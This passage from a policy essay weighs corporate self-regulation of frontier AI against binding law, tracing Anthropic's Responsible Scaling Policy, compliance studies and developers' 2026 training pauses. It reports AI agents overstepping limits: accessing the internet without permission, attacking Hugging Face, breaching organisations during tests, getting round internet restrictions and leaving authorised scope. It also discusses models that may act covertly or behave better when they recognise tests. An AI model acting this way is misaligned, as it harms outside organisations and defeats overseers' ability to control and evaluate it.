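OpenAI's reply has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. There is also no evidence that a government agency would have caught the agents sooner. The incident counts most heavily against letting developers monitor themselves, which Leung never proposed. She wanted independent organisations to do much of the monitoring. Her second premise is still plausible for writing the testing rule, but someone outside the company should check the results.

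### Reach across borders and reach across rivals

Leung also prefers developers because they operate in many countries. If OpenAI adopts the testing rule, it can apply it wherever it trains or sells its models without waiting for a treaty, which no single state can easily do.

However, the collective action problem in AI is largely between companies, and a developer with an office in every capital still could not impose the test on a competitor. California's reach is geographically narrower, but its act binds all the large developers it covers, whether or not they agree with it.

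Leung's own remarks give some reason to doubt that rivals will follow a leader. When an audience member asked why Google had turned down military work that Microsoft accepted, she answered that some companies may care a lot about such questions, while others don't and can get away with it. She was encouraged that only a few developers matter most, since a researcher can identify the people who need persuading. This helps anyone proposing corporate policy, but the advantage is lost if one of those people refuses.

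The White House accord is the nearest thing to an agreement between rivals in 2026, and a government brought its six signers together. Officials met them again in December, when, according to Reuters, the companies said they would adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. All six companies are American, so even this agreement doesn't cover developers in China.

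### When developers' motives are strong enough

Chesterman rejects Leung's third premise. In his Just Security essay, he argues that the companies with the most power to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so, because they gain from releasing ever more powerful models with few safeguards. But profit can also give a company reasons for caution, and their strength depends on the circumstances.

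The wish to avoid costly regulation motivates a company only while it expects such regulation. During much of 2026, US developers could see the White House working to remove state laws and asking for light federal ones, so they had less reason to adopt a strict testing rule to prevent a stricter law. Leung's reasoning also leaves out a cheaper option than behaving as regulators would like, which is to try to stop the law, as CCIA did in Connecticut and xAI did in Colorado. If lobbying is likely to work, a company no longer needs to behave well to avoid regulation.

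By December 2026 the motive had probably grown stronger again. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates, and more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to Lau and colleagues. A developer that expected no federal law in January might reasonably expect one now, although Trump can still veto it.

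Pressure from the public and staff depends less on regulation, because an engineer can resign and a customer can switch to another company whatever Congress does. But people can react only to what they know about, and OpenAI's agents had been accessing the internet without permission for weeks before the public heard of it. Leung conceded in her talk that such pressure sometimes fails and works only if it affects a company's profits.

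Once the public knew, OpenAI opened itself to more scrutiny. In November it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them some of the access its own researchers have, including to source code and training data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but the sentence it quotes states only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. The company was also facing the California suit, a subpoena from Alabama and the accord's deadlines at about the same time, so it would be hard to credit the agreements to public opinion alone. A developer with no reason to fear governments might have offered less.

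The last of Leung's motives, dependence on a functioning world, is just as strong when regulation is unlikely, but it gives managers little guidance about any particular rule. A developer that runs extra tests pays for them alone, while every developer benefits if they prevent a catastrophe. The motive also covers only disasters large enough to disrupt markets or societies. The attack on Hugging Face was serious for that company, but OpenAI reports that it didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or the availability of its products.

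### Frazier's argument for rules that can change quickly

Leung's argument is about who should make the first rules. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, an August 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, gives reasons to prefer companies' rules even after that. His main point for the testing rule is that companies can revise their policies much faster than governments. A US agency generally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing a regulation, while Frazier notes that Google doesn't have to do this to change its own policies.

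Speed is useful because a test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones once every new model passes it. A developer could replace the test within days, whereas a statute that named it would keep companies running it until legislators amended the law. Frazier adds that companies learn more from each change, since even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents. He also thinks states often fail to review their laws and leave bad ones in force.

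He also thinks companies can be more accountable than a distant state government. If California's law effectively governs AI products everywhere, people in Maine live under rules made by officials they cannot vote out, whereas a customer who dislikes a company's rules can switch to another company.

That depends on customers having another developer to switch to, and Frazier calls the need for a strong market an "admittedly large caveat". Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Customers also have little influence over what a developer does before it sells anything. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no customer could have avoided the attack by choosing another product.

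Frazier also admits that companies may keep their experiments secret, and might even hide a safeguard that works well for the public but is bad for business. To address this, he proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which a government reduces the penalties for certain harms and companies share more information in return. This part of his proposal is government policy because a government has to set up the sandbox, even though companies would do most of the experimenting.

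Managers who can improve a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly. They might drop a test just before a release, when a bad result would hurt the company most, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards. Public comment slows improvements, but it also gives people a chance to object before an agency abandons a safeguard. Governments weaken rules too, but legislators in Colorado and the European Union had to pass new laws in public to do so. A developer could copy some of this protection by promising to announce any weakening in advance and to seek its board's approval. Without a law behind that promise, though, the company could withdraw it just as easily.

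## What developers' own rules say and how well they are kept

Developers set out their rules mainly in frontier safety frameworks, specifications of how models should behave, usage policies for customers, and the legal arrangements that determine who owns and directs the company. Some of these are much easier to change than others.

### Who can change each kind of rule and who checks it

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have adopted frontier safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to elect some of its directors. The officer also oversees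 compliance, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked.

California's act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The act may therefore not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in the RSP. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the Frontier Compliance Framework contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally.

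The developer alone decides what goes into a specification of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Anyone can compare a released model's behaviour with the published text, but outsiders can't easily tell how closely the developer followed that text in training, or whether an internal model behaves the same way. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training that conflicts with the constitution.

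The developer also writes, interprets and enforces its own usage policy, sometimes through the model itself. For example, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models since 12 November 2026. Claude enforces the ban mainly by ending the conversation, and Anthropic has not published a full definition of abuse, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026).

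Board and ownership structures are usually the hardest to change, because a company's charter is a legal document that managers cannot rewrite alone. Directors supervise the managers, and shareholders can sue if the directors neglect their duties. But a board's powers over safety may come from rules that are easier to change than the charter. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its RSP to give the trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. The board need only consult the trust before amending the RSP again.

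### How Anthropic's policy worked from 2023

Of the policies that developers have had in place for several years, the RSP is the closest to the researcher's testing rule. It began as a set of if-then commitments, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its announcement of the policy's third version. Anthropic tested its models at regular intervals. If a model reached a stated capability, such as helping people create dangerous weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause.

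Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, since nobody knew what much stronger models would require. The company hoped that by the time it reached those levels, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable, but Williams and Freund point out that the pledge to pause always had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection,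 as long as Anthropic also made the case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It could no longer argue convincingly that its model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its servers, to make a model's weights harder to steal.

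Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, thinks the rule made a difference. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, he says the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) without something much like the RSP. Many teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into products, keep their costs down, handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers deserved exemptions. A public goal made it harder for any team to put off its part. Karnofsky is an insider, but he doubts whether the goal deserved all the effort it received, which makes his account more credible than a company announcement.

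Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It said the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging its own compliance with a standard it had written and then changed.

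Anthropic found some breaches of its own. The version history published by Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings from the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- It omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model in some tests, which could make the model look less capable than it was.
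- It did not design the tests in one area to leave the sixfold safety margin that the policy described.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the requirement for a specific margin. These changes may have been sensible corrections to a first draft, but they also mean that a later reviewer would find Anthropic complying with requirements it had previously missed.

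### Why the thresholds became difficult to apply

An if-then rule works only if the developer can tell whether its condition has been met, and Anthropic increasingly couldn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer establish whether the risk was low or high, since making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how high the risk was. The results were ambiguous, and developers had more powerful models by the time the trial finished.

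The same problem arose with AI research. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company then had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

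### Version 3.0

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on all developers, so a careful one that stops may just leave frontier development to others.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its own plans. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. For a model that can automate AI research, for instance, the developer would have to argue that even a powerful state could not steal or misuse it. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections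 against chemical and biological weapons, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish what it finds.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company has fallen behind. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which was easy to meet because the projects only had to start. Anthropic announced in early April that it had met this goal, then replaced it with more detailed ones.

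Anthropic also set a more demanding goal, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who earn rewards for finding them in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the goal at least specified what it should compare.

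Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other developers' models already create.

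Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an assessment works. Anthropic divides its case on misaligned models into numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that it would probably stop most kinds of catastrophic harm they might attempt. It then lists ways the case could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is questionable as an independent check, because Claude is itself an Anthropic model and the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

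Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and has about 30 days to publish an opinion. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may restrict their criticism only to protect confidential information. Anthropic has also been running reviews that the policy doesn't require. According to Zvi, METR questioned the methods behind one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

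### When Anthropic now promises to pause

The new policy includes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong enough case for safety:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
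- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match those competitors' overall level of safety.

Neither applies in a close race with even one careless rival, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires every competitor at that level to be careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a close race, in which only a few months often separate the leading US developers, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

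In a third situation, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The promises to delay also depend on what counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research and further acceleration is likely.

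In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. If progress doubled, they would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic added in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company could therefore hand much of its research to Claude without either promise taking effect.

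The other revisions since February have been mixed. In April Anthropic gave the trust its new powers over outside review. In July it replaced its promise to show complete Risk Reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was too sensitive to share widely. It also promised to disclose when it removes material from a public version.

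After readers questioned the February text, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither promise applies, but its managers would decide whether to do so.

### The dispute over dropping the pause pledge

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. He mainly objected that the old policy distorted the safety work it was supposed to encourage. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, because it could not achieve the security it would then need. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want its assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure.

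The old goals may also have drawn effort away from more useful work. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic concentrated on a few impressive measures to protect model weights and neglected many small improvements in ordinary security. He compares the new roadmap to a runner's goal of beating a personal best instead of the world record, which makes the runner faster because it is achievable.

Karnofsky also denies that the pledge was ever permanent. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and thought of the first RSP as a draft. In 2024 he argued for publishing such rules early and revising them often, so that companies could find out which safeguards are practical and legislators could later require those that work. His essay from that year, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggested escape clauses for developers whose rivals ignored similar rules.

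Critics replied that many people had understood the policy differently. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the RSP tied the company's hands. Another said that people had relied on the pledge in choosing careers. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards, not to remove the link between danger and pausing. Critics also cited Karnofsky's own 2024 essay, which defined an if-then commitment as including a delay "if needed", with no condition about what rivals did.

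Their deeper objection is that a promise doesn't commit anyone if its maker can cancel it at will. On this view, the old policy never determined when Anthropic would pause, because its leaders would change the policy if they no longer wanted to pause when the time came.

Karnofsky answers that a policy change that took a year of difficult work was hardly made at will. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He also doesn't believe that any frontier developer would pause on its own for long because of a policy like the old pledge, so he sees little loss in admitting this.

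The written policy supports Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had reserved the right to change course. But that doesn't fully answer the people who relied on what employees told them, especially if the exception was in a footnote. Both sides agree that a pledge can't stop determined leaders from going ahead if they can rewrite it, and can only make doing so embarrassing and damaging. The critics valued that deterrent, whereas Karnofsky thinks it mostly discouraged honest risk assessment. The timing of the February decision on AI R&D-4 fits either view, since Anthropic may have dropped the threshold because it could no longer measure it or because the threshold was about to become inconvenient.

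Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a pledge it wouldn't keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a set capability level.

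### Studies of many developers

Anthropic has published more about its compliance than most developers, so its record is little guide to theirs. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined a year later. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

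The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A company could have scored zero despite strong security if it disclosed nothing about it. Two years after a public promise, outsiders therefore could not tell whether these companies had protected their models.

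In May 2024, developers at an AI summit in Seoul made another set of promises, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of these on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

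This second study graded what companies wrote, not what they did, so a developer could be more or less careful in practice than its grade indicates. The study also predates version 3.0 of the RSP. Still, the two studies together suggest that the researcher with a testing rule should include in it what the company will publish, because otherwise nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran the tests.

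### What developers did in 2026 when safety and schedule conflicted

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their models in the second half of 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India. The last row draws on Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

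| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | Circumstances | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls | It could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework | Closest to a written rule |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Discretion |
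| August | Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Discretion |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access during training | Discretion |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Discretion |
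| November | Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model until January | It wanted better security and alignment | Discretion |

The first case is the best evidence that a written threshold can affect a schedule. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. It later confirmed the rating and began releasing the model in September, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. The threshold led to stronger controls and a short delay.

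In the other cases, managers seem to have reacted to incidents or test results without a rule requiring a pause. OpenAI's framework did not require it to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks after an attack on another company. The reason for its September pause is also unclear, since the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge. The decision on GPT-6.1 became public through a Wall Street Journal report, so outsiders can't easily check what the tests found or how bad a result had to be to prompt the decision.

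No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. In an essay published on the 30th, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to meet a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, many of them from the teams that make its models more capable. Mathur reports that it had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number gives some support to Karnofsky's worry about neglected ordinary security, although Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry.

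Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". As under the old RSP, work waits for safeguards, but Anthropic named no threshold that the model had crossed and no test that the safeguards must pass. The delay fits the passage about strongly considering a pause much better than it fits either of the two promises to delay.

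One weakly sourced report complicates this reading. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, says Anthropic activated part of the RSP shortly before it sold shares to the public on 19 November. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have had a highly capable model. The promises to delay could then have applied, but only if Anthropic also had a clear lead or all its rivals were careful.

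The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than developers usually fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although Anthropic also faced growing criticism from former allies in AI safety. Investors might have reacted differently to a much longer pause, and Amodei described delays in launching models as "costly".

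These events are compatible with Karnofsky's prediction, which was about pauses that a policy forces on a company. Developers did stop work on their own for weeks at a time in 2026, but mostly because their leaders chose to. So for anyone proposing corporate policy, persuading those leaders may have mattered more than the wording of the frameworks. A change of leadership or a closer race could also end the practice without anyone breaking a rule.

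Amodei announced one new rule that outsiders could in principle check. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rule comes from an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and is not in the July version of the RSP. If Anthropic adds it to the RSP, the board would have to approve any later change and the company would have to publish that change.

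## The argument for binding law

The developers that held back models in 2026 mostly did so because their leaders chose to. Supporters of binding law give two reasons not to rely on such choices. A developer doesn't pay for most of the harm its models could do to other people, and a developer that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. Either reason could hold without the other. A developer with no rivals might still skip precautions that mainly protect other people, and developers that would pay in full for any accident might still rush to keep up with each other.

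### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard, such as testing every new model for hacking ability before its staff use it. In invented figures, the safeguard costs 10 and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cause 5,000 in harm. The developer would bear 500 of that harm through repairs, lost customers and lawsuits, and other people would bear the remaining 4,500.

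On average, the safeguard saves the developer 1 percent of 500, which is 5. Since it costs 10, a developer that cares only about profit leaves it out. For society as a whole, including the developer, the safeguard saves 1 percent of 5,000, which is 50, at the same cost of 10. By leaving it out, the developer makes itself 5 better off and society 40 worse off. Its managers may make this choice even if they fully understand the risk.

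Legislators can change the decision by making the developer pay for more of the harm. If it expected to pay more than 1,000 of the 5,000, it would add the safeguard to save money. In *Slippery slop*, the former FTC chair Lina Khan argues that much of this law already exists. Companies are liable for dangerous products and for negligence, and several judges have ruled at an early stage that such cases against AI companies can go ahead. She still wants Congress to legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems.

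Liability works badly for the largest harms. If the developer's assets are worth only 800, it can't lose more than that, even if a court holds it responsible for all 5,000. Its expected loss is then 1 percent of 800, or 8, which is less than the safeguard costs. Victims also have to show who caused the harm, and they get compensation only afterwards. A legal duty to run the tests avoids these problems, because an inspector can check whether the developer has run them before anything goes wrong.

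However, whoever writes such a duty needs some idea of the numbers. If the chance of an accident is really 0.1 percent, the safeguard saves society only 5, and a law requiring it wastes money. Nobody has reliable figures for the worst accidents that AI might cause, and people who disagree about regulation often disagree about these figures too.

Engineers can sometimes solve the problem without a law. If they reduced the cost of the safeguard from 10 to 4, the developer would adopt it to save 5. Karnofsky relies heavily on this approach in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks a frontier developer can invent cheap safety measures that its rivals will then copy. In the example, the developer would voluntarily adopt any safeguard that costs less than 5. Society would also benefit from safeguards that cost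 between 5 and 50, but a profit-seeking developer would adopt them only if a law required it.

### Competition between developers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, can each be Careful, which means running the tests and waiting for the results, or Fast, which means skipping them. The table shows what each developer gets, and higher numbers are better.

| | Birch is Careful | Birch is Fast |
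|---|---|---|
| Alder is Careful | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder is Fast | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If Birch goes fast, Alder gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So Alder gains 1 by going fast whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

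A penalty of more than 1 for going fast reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, going fast is worth 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while being careful is still worth 3 and 1 respectively. Both developers are then careful, neither pays the penalty, and both do better than without the law. A developer can therefore have a good commercial reason to ask for a law that restricts it.

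Amodei described "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in his first essay on pacing AI development, in September 2026. Karpf (2026) quotes this line with approval in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and adds that regulation changes which uses of a technology the market rewards.

If Alder and Birch only promised each other to be careful, each would still gain 1 by breaking the promise. But a penalty could come from customers or staff instead of a court, since they might abandon a developer if they found out it had broken its word. Outside evaluators working inside both companies would make discovery more likely. The two developers might also keep a promise because they expect to deal with each other for years and each fears retaliation. Fear of retaliation works less well if one fast move could give a developer a lasting lead, which many people in the industry expect from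 AI that can improve itself.

### Karnofsky's objection

In the same interview, Karnofsky denies that the AI race is a coordination problem of this kind. He thinks too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so they wouldn't slow down even if everyone else did. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win. He thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

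To model this, suppose Birch prefers a race to a truce. It now gets 3 if both developers go fast and 2 if both are careful, and all other payoffs stay the same.

| | Birch is Careful | Birch is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is Careful | Alder 3, Birch 2 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder is Fast | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 3 |

Birch would refuse a voluntary agreement, because it would get 2 instead of the 3 it gets from racing. Alder couldn't profitably pay Birch to join either, since Alder would gain only 1 from the agreement, the same amount Birch would lose. A law can still make both developers careful, but it needs a larger penalty. The penalty must now exceed 2, because Birch gains 2 by going fast whether Alder is careful (4 instead of 2) or fast (3 instead of 1).

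Karnofsky's objection therefore weakens the case for voluntary agreements more than the case for law. He seems to agree, since he says he sees no way to make the risk low unless government policy plays an important part. He thinks people could be really confident of safety only if everyone complied with the same rules.

The objection does make legislation harder to get right. Birch loses from an effective law, so it has a reason to lobby against one. A weak law can also hurt the developer that was willing to cooperate. If legislators set the penalty at 1.5, thinking they were dealing with the original game, Alder would be careful while Birch kept going fast, and Alder would get 1, which is less than it got with no law.

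It is hard to tell how many real developers resemble Birch. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its general direction. That suggests more willingness to slow down than Karnofsky saw in 2025. But Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on Amodei's plans. A developer like Birch might also publicly endorse a slowdown, because it would benefit if its rivals took the idea seriously.

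### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some sceptics of self-regulation think that developers' attitudes hardly matter. Frontier models need enormous amounts of money and computing power, which come from investors and large technology companies that expect a return. If a developer gives up too much profit for safety, these backers can support a rival instead. Cautious developers must then act like the others or drop out, which leaves only companies that maximise profit at the frontier. The sceptics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered him and his staff jobs, and he was back in charge within days.

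If this argument is right, every frontier developer is like the company in the first example. It will adopt only those safeguards that pay for themselves, perhaps because customers like reliable models.

Events in 2026 don't fit the strict version of the argument. Developers postponed training and releases for weeks at a time, and Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that before its November public offering, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Investors still put in $81 billion, which The Week's *Anthropic* calls the largest initial public offering in history. Actualno, citing CNBC, also reports that the shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay.

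Caution may also attract recruits. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. In the first game, this raises the payoff from being careful, and if the increase were more than 1, neither developer would need a law. Zvi suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. Karnofsky's point about hiring also weakens the argument, since engineers who want to win would prefer a faster company.

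A weaker version of the profit argument still holds. Anthropic kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that it postponed training. Its investors have accepted a short delay, but no frontier developer has yet given up its place at the frontier, so we don't know whether investors would accept that. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it promised to pause only where doing so wouldn't simply leave frontier development to careless rivals. The Week also quotes a Bloomberg columnist who compares Anthropic with Facebook, which kept talking about its mission after going public while making its product more addictive. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, so it is too early to know how shareholders will affect its decisions.

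### Amodei's calls for law

The developers themselves now ask for law, and Anthropic has asked for stricter laws over time. In 2025 it supported laws that mainly required developers to publish information. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it was time for more binding regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated, and wanted rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing for models.

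On 12 September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had become more worried because AI was helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within six to twelve months, he warned, similar but more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed three steps:

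- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei proposed pursuing voluntary standards alongside regulation, because laws take time. The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* quotes a statement in which Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "hoax".

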